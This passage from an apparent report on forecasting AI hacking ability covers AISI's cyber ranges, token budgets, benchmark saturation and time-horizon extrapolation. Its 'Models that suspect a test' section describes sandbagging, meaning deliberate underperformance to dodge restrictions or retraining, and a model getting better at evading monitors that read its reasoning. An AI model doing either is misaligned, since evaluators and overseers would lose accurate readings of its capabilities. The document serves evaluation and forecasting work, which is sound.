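Both Astra models succeeded every time, apart from one GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure fault cut short. GPT-6 Astra's runs took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra, from the same product generation, typically took nearly two-thirds less time and cost about 60% less, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt, although AISI says more time, more tokens or different prompting might have helped.

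The range took five months to design, build and secure, and the model beat it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, in a post that Constantin quotes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects to some coverage that compared the five months with the model's five hours, because building a test is a different task from passing it. The five months are more useful as evidence about forecasting. Thesis9 also reports that AISI has repeatedly had to raise its forecasts this year. Unbiased forecasts would sometimes need lowering, so a run of upward revisions suggests that each one was too small.

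### The limits of Zero Energy

Most of the differences between Zero Energy and a real target made the attack easier, so a forecaster who takes the result to mean that AI can break into any well-defended company will set the date for that capability too early.

A mistake in the router's settings gave the models a head start that AISI did not intend. They could forge connections that appeared to come from inside the network, which let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI says they effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold. Testers can catch this kind of error by comparing the route a model took with the barriers the designers expected it to meet. In the next version, AISI will test models starting outside the network separately from models starting with a foothold.

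The network also had no person or AI responding to alarms, only automated protection on the machines. Results from the security-testing company Irregular suggest that this matters. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on three kinds of short tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on both attacking networks and finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85%. On evasion, the skill that Zero Energy tested least, it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model.

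AISI had also switched off some Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they worked badly inside the simulation. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Because the cyber safeguards were off, the result describes what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating those safeguards. OpenAI reserves its more permissive version for approved security users.

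The models also had no internet access and no human to steer them, which held them back. AISI says a better set-up or a bigger budget could improve the results. The network's small size gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. That is fair for their general hacking skill, but it doesn't mean they would beat a live security team.

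The result strengthens the case for OpenAI's Critical rating. A model can qualify through working attacks on "many" hardened systems, but the published evidence for that was thin. It can also qualify by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal, which AISI says the Astra models did on Zero Energy. Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real products and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two findings are compatible if a network with some protections off and no one monitoring it counts as hardened but not fully hardened. A forecasting question about "hardened" targets therefore needs to specify which protections are in place.

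### How a small budget hides a capability

A model's score depends on how long the tester lets it work. AISI and Irregular measured this effect in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* by giving models released up to and including November 2025 far larger budgets than testers normally allow. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of action. AISI also gave the models a tool for condensing their earlier work so they could keep track of a long attempt. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones.

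AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so that each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(token budget)

Here *a* sets the starting level and *b* is the gain from each doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is 25 times the smaller one, or about 4.6 doublings, so *b* is about 5.4 percentage points.

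Suppose a government has chosen a score of 30% as its warning level, and new models add 10 points every four months at any given token budget. Officials test a model with 2 million tokens, see a score of 5%, and expect new models to reach the warning level in ten months. With 50 million tokens, the same model already reaches that level, so the officials expect ten months of lead time only because they tested with a small budget.

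In Zero Energy, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, at least half of the twelve successes would have counted as failures.

If a model's success rate is still climbing when the token budget runs out, that is a sign the budget was too small to show what the model can do. Mythos Preview's success rate was still climbing at 100 million tokens on AISI's cyber ranges. A score published without its budget is suspect because it may have the same problem. Low budgets also shorten the measured time horizon, which affects any trend based on it.

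Cost is a weak reason to set a low token limit. An attempt at 50 million tokens cost AISI around $10 on average, and none cost as much as $60. The expense comes from running many tasks many times. Irregular proposes choosing a budget by calculating the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this figure falls at first because more attempts succeed, then rises once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that will fail anyway. Its lowest point is also a rough estimate of what the attack would cost a criminal.

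Unequal token budgets can also make progress look faster than it was. On The Last Ones, AISI gave two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, at most 10 million tokens, while recent models had up to 100 million. AISI plots progress against tokens spent, so readers can compare models at the same budget. Someone who compared only each model's best result would overestimate the improvement and expect the next capability too early.

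It isn't clear how far any of this applies outside cyber. AISI notes that results from METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, suggest that the gains may not continue on all software engineering tasks. A forecaster should not apply the cyber correction to a biology score without new measurements.

### Tests that models outgrow

A saturated test can make an estimate too early or too late. If people treat the test as equivalent to the real-world task, a perfect score makes the capability look closer than it is. But later models can't score above 100%, so scores level off, and someone looking at them a year later might think progress had stopped.

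Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored only 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt from recent flaws. A perfect score can therefore be very misleading. Rebuilding a test with new material is one of the best checks, although it doesn't show how much of the drop was due to memory, since the new flaws may also have been harder.

Irregular's results show that the apparent size of an advance depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were six points apart on its short network-attack tasks, which alone would suggest that little had changed. On FrontierCyber, where models attack current software and hardware with no planted flaws, the number of solved challenges rose from 34 to 86 out of 226. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, so the test can still measure further improvement.

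Public tests are quickly becoming too easy for AI. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, using extra training and human expertise. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* also quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." A low score on a public test may therefore reflect limited effort by the testers more than the limits of the model.

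A range like Zero Energy takes five months to build. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber task that models can complete more than doubles in that time. If an institute waits for a model to beat its hardest range before starting the next, it will be unable to tell for about five months how much further the best models have advanced, so it needs at least one harder range under construction at all times.

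### Checkpoints and chance

A model's abilities can change while its name stays the same. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and failed Cooling Tower, while a later checkpoint completed them in six of ten and three of ten. Pre-release testers are especially likely to receive an early checkpoint, which makes the capability look further away than it will be at release. Test reports should therefore identify the checkpoint and its date. If the developer keeps training the model after the tests, the tester should repeat at least the hardest ones before release.

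With only ten attempts, though, some of the difference could be luck. Two equally able models would differ by at least three successes in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The improvement on The Last Ones is weak evidence of a real gain by itself, but the success on Cooling Tower makes one more likely. Published accounts of GPT-5.5's record on The Last Ones also differ, reporting either two or three successes in ten attempts.

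Small samples are most misleading when a model fails. A model that would succeed in a quarter of attempts still has about a 6% chance of failing ten in a row. That success rate is dangerous, because an attacker who can afford $168 a run can keep trying. "No successes in ten attempts" should be reported to officials as "a success rate probably below about 26%". Officials who take it to mean "can't do it" will overestimate how much time they have.

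### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly notice when someone might be testing them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of how a model chooses to behave) in 96% of cases. Anthropic also found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and said this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

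The main worry for estimates of lead time is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A model would have a reason to sandbag if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions or retraining, and its capabilities would then look further off than they are. The 96% figure does not show that models sandbag, because it comes from tests of behaviour, and a model can notice a test without failing it on purpose. AISI's cyber results give little reason to suspect sandbagging in the Astra models, since a model that solves Zero Energy every time can't be hiding much of the ability that the range measures. Failures are the results that need checking, especially in biology, where evaluators can't follow up a poor score by testing the dangerous task itself.

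A model may be sandbagging if it fails easy tasks while passing harder ones of the same kind, or if its score rises sharply after the tester trains it on a handful of worked examples, too few to have taught it the skill. Testers can also read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this check is becoming less reliable. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), says the model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

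A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also raise its score. A model with its safeguards on may agree to attack a network because it believes the network is fake, even though it would refuse to attack a real company. Misuse of the public version would then look nearer than it is. Testers can check for this by giving the model the same task with and without obvious signs of an exercise, such as invented company names, and comparing how often it refuses. More realistic tests would reduce both errors, but they are more dangerous to run, as AISI found when it gave its agents access to the internet.

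## Extrapolating hacking ability from the length of tasks

A test score describes one model at one time. To estimate a lead time, a forecaster also needs to know how fast models are improving, on a scale that still works when testers replace an easy test with a harder one. One such scale is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a stated probability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) developed the method at METR for software work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and other researchers soon applied it to hacking. Some of the resulting forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

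### From timed experts to a date

METR first gave skilled professionals the same self-contained tasks as the models and timed their successful attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of those times, so a task that takes one expert one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. The original 170 tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours.

Each model then attempted every task about eight times, and METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure. From these results it fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that converts the length of a task into a probability of success:

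p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the probability is one half. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h / 2^(1.39 / β)

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At a ratio of five, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 80 minutes would have an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

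The last step is to plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth:

horizon after m months = current horizon × 2^(m / D)

*D* is the doubling time in months. Rearranging the formula gives the lead time:

months to target = D × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

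Going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, or 15 months if *D* is five.

METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A curve that levels off is hard to fit before growth starts to slow, because its early part also looks exponential. The exponential therefore summarises past results well, but METR has no theory that requires the next model to follow it.

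A time horizon measures how long tasks take a human expert, though people often misread it as the time a model spends working. Models are typically several times faster than the expert on the tasks they complete. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can also be much more reliable on some two-hour tasks than on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

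This matters for misuse because an attacker can retry, which helps with tasks a model solves some of the time but not with those it always fails. The choice between 50% and 80% reliability also changes the forecast date. With a fivefold gap between the two horizons and a doubling time of 4.7 months, models reach a given task length at 80% reliability about 11 months after reaching it at 50%.

### Estimates for hacking

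*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), an early study self-funded by a software engineer, found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes and that horizons were doubling about every five months. It used 552 tasks from five sets, from one-second terminal commands to a competition problem that took 25 hours to solve. Each model attempted each task once and could use its tools at most 25 times on the hardest problems.

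The human times were the weakest part. Peters estimated most of them with help from AI. Only the 40 tasks from one benchmark, CyBench, had times from real people, and those were the times of the first team to solve each problem in a competition. The fastest team in the world needs less time than a typical professional, so these times made the tasks seem too short and the models' horizons too low. Peters thinks this could explain much of the tenfold gap between the six minutes and METR's figure for software.

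Peters also wrote that a five-month doubling time would turn six minutes into a week in a little over five years. The formula gives 3.6 years if a week means 40 working hours, or four and a half years if it means all 168 hours.

Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, published a larger study in 2026. The two studies aren't entirely independent, because Peters worked on both. Peters says in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that grants for a move into AI safety research led to the group's formation. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, Lyptus used 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals calibrated the time estimates. Its benchmarks included tests on real software flaws as well as competition puzzles. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. GPT-5.3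 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines.

On one chart, the two studies would show the horizon rising from six minutes to three hours in about eight months. Most of that rise probably comes from the change of method, since the tasks, human times and budgets all differed. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, a horizon of three hours in February 2026 corresponds to a little over an hour eight months earlier, more than ten times Peters's figure of six minutes. Forecasters should therefore take the current horizon and the doubling time from the same study.

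AISI's estimates are the most useful for a government because the institute repeated them with the same kind of test. AISI focuses on 80% reliability. It timed experts on over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its November estimate. The February figure covers the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

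To compare these rates with METR's, it helps to convert them into growth per year, which is 2^(12 / D):

| Estimate | Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in the horizon per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, hacking, 2025 | 2019 | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 | Not given | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 | Late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
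| Lyptus, hacking, 2026 | 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus, hacking, 2026 | 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Kwa and colleagues, software, 2025 | 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times |

The estimates for recent models are close together, at about five months. They agree much less about the level, and the token budget is one reason. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, and its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.76 doublings. At 5.7 months each, the larger budget was worth ten months of progress:

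5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months

Lyptus's researchers took this as a sign that they were underestimating the rate of progress as well as the current level. A low token budget makes the trend line too shallow only if newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, and AISI has found that they do. If a low budget cut every model's horizon to a third, the line would be lower but just as steep.

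### A forecast from 16 minutes

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025. AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens the model would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Suppose an official wanted to know when a model would be equally reliable on eight-hour tasks. Eight hours is 480 minutes, so the target was 30 times the current horizon:

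log₂(480 / 16) ≈ 4.9 doublings

| Doubling time | Forecast lead time | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 39 months | About the end of 2028 |
| 4.7 months | 23 months | August 2027 |

Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, about seven months after Sonnet 4.5. It completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more in every attempt, under the same token cap. Extrapolation at the eight-month rate had placed this level about 32 months later than it arrived, and extrapolation at the 4.7-month rate about 16 months later.

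The test slightly favors the 4.7-month rate, because AISI did not estimate that rate until February. But starting the test in February would hardly have improved the forecast. If the horizon had followed that trend, it would have reached about 33 minutes by the end of February, and the official would still have expected to wait 18 months, when the actual wait was about two.

This result can't be used to calculate a new doubling time, because AISI's tests can't establish Mythos Preview's time horizon. Nearly five doublings in seven months would mean one every six weeks, but that figure depends on knowing the model's time horizon.

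Six long tasks are too few to confirm, on their own, a horizon above eight hours at 80% reliability. If a model could reliably solve 80% of all the hacking tasks that take experts eight to twelve hours, and AISI had picked six of them at random, the model would have had about a 26% chance of solving all six. A model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would still have had a 5% chance. Success on the shorter tasks adds some support for a horizon above eight hours.

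It is even harder to say how far above eight hours the horizon might be. Fitting a logistic curve requires failures to locate where success starts to fall, and Mythos Preview had almost none on the longest tasks. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the model's score would be the same whether its success started to fall at 15 hours or at 100. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes AISI's chart as showing wide ranges of uncertainty around both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

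GPT-5.5's performance makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to one model. GPT-5.5 came from a different company and completed five of the six long tasks every time under the cap, and the sixth every time without it. But both models were tested on the same six tasks, so if those are unusually easy for AI, both results are too high.

The estimates of how long the tasks take people could also be wrong, because AISI has only a few human timings for its longest tasks. But the error would have to be very large for the forecast to be right. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon should have grown from 16 minutes to about 45 minutes by April. The six tasks would fit that trend only if experts could complete them in about 45 minutes, less than a tenth of the time AISI assigned to them. Even if the tasks took experts two hours, the forecast wait would have been 14 months, twice the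 actual wait.

So the forecast was badly wrong about AISI's tasks, even though nobody knows the exact size of the jump. It is less clear whether the forecast was equally wrong about attacks on real companies, because AISI's tasks are self-contained problems with no one defending the system.

### Why AISI's check gave no warning

AISI had tested whether its 4.7-month estimate depended too much on one model. It refitted the curve leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. With a 16-minute start, that range gives a lead time of 20 to 25 months. The event came after seven months, but an official could easily have taken this narrow range for the uncertainty in the forecast.

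Leaving out one model shows whether a single unusual result explains the slope of the past trend, but not whether the trend will continue. Every version of the curve is fitted to models from before the break, on the assumption that progress was exponential at a constant rate, so the versions can agree closely and all be wrong about the next model.

A better check is to fit the trend to models released before a cut-off date, see how well it predicts the later ones, then move the cut-off forward and repeat. The typical error in these past forecasts is a much better guide to the error in the next one. The guide is rough because there are so few leading models, but it would at least have exposed a problem with AISI's estimates. The November estimate of 8 months was far outside the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months that the later check produced.

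Several new models in a row above the trend line are another sign of acceleration, because new models should fall on both sides of a correct trend. Kwa and colleagues noticed in early 2025 that OpenAI's o3 was above METR's long-run software trend, and suggested that progress might have sped up. In Lyptus's data, the two newest models were above both the line from 2019 and the steeper one from 2024.

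Even a correct trend leaves some uncertainty about individual models. Developers release leading models a few times a year, and one release can cover several months of average progress. This matters most for short lead times, because a single strong release can reach a target that is one doubling away, whatever the average rate.

### Choosing where the trend starts

The same data can produce very different doubling times depending on which years a forecaster includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. A longer period has more data but includes years when companies trained models differently. A shorter one better reflects current methods, but a few models can determine the result.

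METR's software forecasts provide a second test. In METR's January data, Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a little over nine months later. The three doubling times give these predictions for the best model at that date:

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Predicted 50% horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
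| 2019 | 196 days | 14 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 49 hours |

METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, so the trend since 2024 came closest to the new result. The comparison is approximate because METR had added longer tasks to its tests in the meantime.

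Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave more weight to the long-run trend, and her forecast was too cautious. On 14 January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, already considered her forecast much too conservative. The result of a working week is near the top of her range, with more than a month of the year left.

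The recent trend won't always give the better forecast. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay on the January update, accepted that progress had been faster since 2024 but expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, and the essay argued that they could not keep doing so as quickly once it took up a large share of their computing budgets. The November figures show no such slowdown yet, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth per year. But 3.6 months is longer than the 89 days that METR measured in January, so a forecaster who assumed that progress would keep accelerating would have been wrong too.

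The choice of tasks can matter as much as the starting year. METR's January update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, even though both estimates used largely the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Kwa and colleagues' 2025 paper also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repairs, and found a doubling time of around 70 days, whereas METR's own tasks gave 143 days for models from 2024. Task lengths in the public test were estimates of how long a repair would take an engineer who already knew the code, which may have made the easier tasks look too short.

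AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking was close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software data over a similar period at the same 80% reliability. Including Mythos Preview shortened the software figure only to 4 months, which suggests that the jump was larger in hacking than in software generally. However, METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the tests it used then. The agreement between the two fields before April was therefore weak evidence that neither would jump.

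### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

The method estimates a task's difficulty from how long it takes people. Different tasks are hard for people and for models, so a forecaster needs to know where the estimate is unreliable.

An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor has little effect on the forecast. If every time is double what it should be, the current horizon and the target both double, and their ratio is unchanged. The forecast goes wrong when the target comes from outside the test. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix software problems as the people who maintained the software. Suppose an official asks when AI will be able to do a task that takes an experienced intruder eight hours, but the test's times come from people new to each system. The same task could take those people 40 to 144 hours, which would be the target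 on the test's scale. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that adds 11 to 20 months to the lead time.

Errors that grow with the length of the task are more serious because they change the slope. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, so testers rely more on guesses. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a cheaper way to estimate these times. It estimates a task's difficulty from how well various models do on it, then uses tasks that people have completed to convert difficulty into human time. This would let testers cover many more tasks, but it could hide a jump in a particular skill. If models suddenly became good at one kind of hacking, the method could underestimate how long those tasks take people.

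A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can complete may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. It estimated from the data how difficulty changes with the time a task takes humans, whereas METR had assumed that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR had assumed. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

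Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes falls within this flat stretch. If AISI's hacking tasks behave in the same way, which nobody has shown, going from 16 to 30 minutes, roughly the first of the 4.9 doublings, required almost no extra ability. Removing it leaves four doublings, from 30 minutes to eight hours. At 4.7 months each, they would take about 19 months, still far more than seven months. The flat stretch can also cause an error in the other direction, because models crossing it appear to improve very quickly, and a trend fitted to that period could predict later capabilities too early.

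Researchers also disagree about how models would perform on tasks longer than any in the test. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. If so, its success rate would halve every time the task grew by a fixed length, and forecasters could use its results on short tasks to calculate its chances on long ones. But a constant failure rate would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, while Kwa and colleagues measured a quarter to a sixth.

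Later analyses found that failure rates appear to fall as a task goes on, and Ord now thinks the constant rate is probably wrong. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the average rate may be falling even though no individual attempt becomes less likely to fail. Suppose half of long tasks are easy for a model and half are nearly impossible. The nearly impossible ones fail early, leaving mostly easy ones, so the average failure rate drops. Success rates across tasks of different lengths can't distinguish between these explanations. Mythos Preview's success at twelve hours is encouraging evidence about its chances at forty if models really do fail less often later in a task, but much weaker evidence if AISI's long tasks were simply ones that suit AI.

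Kwa and colleagues also found that models do worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. Messy tasks include those where the situation changes or the model gets no clear feedback. Intrusions into defended networks have both problems, so a model's time horizon is probably longer than the operations it could complete against a real target.

AI with a short time horizon can still play a large part in a long operation. In November 2025, a few months after Peters measured the six-minute horizon, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. In a later update, Peters cites Anthropic's estimate that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and directed the campaign, so the model could work on smaller pieces. Time horizons are therefore better for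 predicting when AI could run an attack alone than when it will become useful to attackers.

### Forecasting after a jump

By May 2026 AISI had to forecast from two models far above its trend, without knowing whether progress had become permanently faster. This makes a large difference to the forecast date. If the best 80% horizon in April was exactly eight hours, for example, and the next target is 40 hours, the target is 2.3 doublings away. If the jump was isolated and the old rate resumed, the horizon would reach the target in 11 months, in March 2027. If the horizon had begun to double every six weeks, it would reach the target in a little over three months, in July or August 2026.

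Planning for both dates and looking for evidence that favors one is better than averaging them, which would hide the disagreement. By September, five months after the jump, the old rate would have produced a horizon of about 17 hours and the faster rate one of about 90 hours. A model at either level would probably solve nearly everything in a test suite whose longest task takes 12 hours, so the results wouldn't show which rate was right. The next forecast would therefore benefit most from testing models on new tasks that take experts between 20 and 100 hours.

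*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the two Astra models have since beaten AISI's hardest cyber range. This confirms that hacking ability kept improving after April, but it doesn't provide a new doubling time, because AISI has too few ranges to include them in its time-horizon calculation. Until AISI has enough longer tasks, the 4.7-month rate is best used for the later of two planning dates. The earlier date should assume another jump like the one in April, when AI reached a level of ability 16 months before the August 2027 date projected from the trend.

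## Predicting one domain from compute and general ability

AISI based its hacking forecasts only on hacking tests, which had been run on few models. A forecaster can also predict how capable the best models will be overall, then estimate how a model at that level would score on a hacking or biology test. General ability is easier to track because researchers have tested hundreds of models on dozens of subjects. But this method can't anticipate a jump in only one subject, as seems to have happened with hacking in April 2026.

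### From a release date to a test score

The first step needs a single number for general ability. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no maximum and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index of the best models has risen in a roughly straight line, so the forecast is simple:

future index = current index + g × t

Here *g* is the yearly rise in points and *t* is the number of years. Epoch AI estimates that *g* has been 14 since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. When the index was new, five points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, close to the recent rates that METR and AISI measured directly.

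The second step converts the index into a test score with a logistic curve, the same S-shape that METR uses for task lengths:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (index − D)))

*D* is the test's difficulty, the index value at which a model scores 50%. The slope α is high when the questions are all about equally hard, because models then go from failing most of them to passing most of them within a few index points. The same model can score very differently on two tests. A version of GPT-5 mini that Epoch AI lists with an index of 142 scored 78% on mock papers for a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder test.

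A hypothetical hacking test has a *D* of 170 and an α of 0.25. The index values below come from Epoch AI's trend line, rounded to whole points.

| Date | General index | Expected score on the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | 162 | 12% |
| 1 January 2027, low end of the 90% range | 166 | 27% |
| 1 January 2027, central forecast | 170 | 50% |
| 1 January 2027, high end of the 90% range | 176 | 82% |

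In a forecast less than seven months ahead, uncertainty about general ability alone means the score could be anywhere from weak to strong. If the government's warning level is 80%, the best model would need an index of about 175.5 to reach it, 13.5 points above the June level. That gain would take a little under 12 months at 14 points a year, or 27 months at six points a year, the rate Epoch AI found for earlier models without reasoning.

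Errors in the curve also shift the forecast date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind the index and warns that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because so few models have scored well on them. If *D* is five points too high, the forecast date is about four months too late.

Some tests also have a maximum achievable score below 100%. In ExploitGym, models try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks, but its creators estimate that this is possible for only 60% to 70% of the flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) therefore treats 65% as the maximum score. OpenAI reports a score of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, which would be about two-thirds of that maximum.

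A forecaster can replace the release date with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Ho and colleagues use this relationship:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

They estimate *k* at 0.168 on their own scale, where the best models gain about 0.55 units a year. The term *b* rises as training methods improve. On their central estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold every year, although the estimates range from no fall to fiftyfold. If the central figure is right, models below a fixed legal threshold, such as California's 10²⁶ operations, can be more capable each year. Compute would be a better input than dates if outsiders knew it, since a company has to secure the chips before it can train the model. But most leading developers no longer publish how much compute they use, so forecasters usually have to use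 dates.

### How past forecasts turned out

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto showed in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) that the approach could work without training new models. They took the scores of 77 public models on standard tests and looked for the weighted averages that best accounted for the differences between models. A single average, which they interpret as general capability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three together accounted for about 97%. They then accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a model to act over several steps, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5.

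Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six routes from an input to a test score. They fitted each route to older models and measured its error on newer leading ones, using 38 models and six tests. As their measure of general ability they tried both Ruan's main average and Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers users prefer. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

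| Route to the test score | Starting from release date | Starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the main average of test scores | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |

Forecasts that started from a date had a quarter to a third less error when they first predicted general ability and then used it to predict ability in the domain. But some of the test periods were only two months long, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate a forecast for the following year would be.

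In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast results on Cybench, the set of 40 hacking problems that Peters also used, by predicting Elo from date and then test score from Elo. They predicted January 2026 scores of 55% with a simple set-up and 66% with the best available one. They expected the better set-up to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% range from April 2026 to April 2029.

Progress was faster than forecast. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 89% on first attempts. Anthropic had released that model in November 2025, so by January the forecast for the better set-up was 23 points too low. In February 2026 Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, ten months before the central forecast for 90% and two months before the start of the 95% range. The same summary gives Opus 4.6 a perfect score on first attempts, while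 AI World reports that the model needed up to 30 tries at each problem, but progress was faster than forecast on either account.

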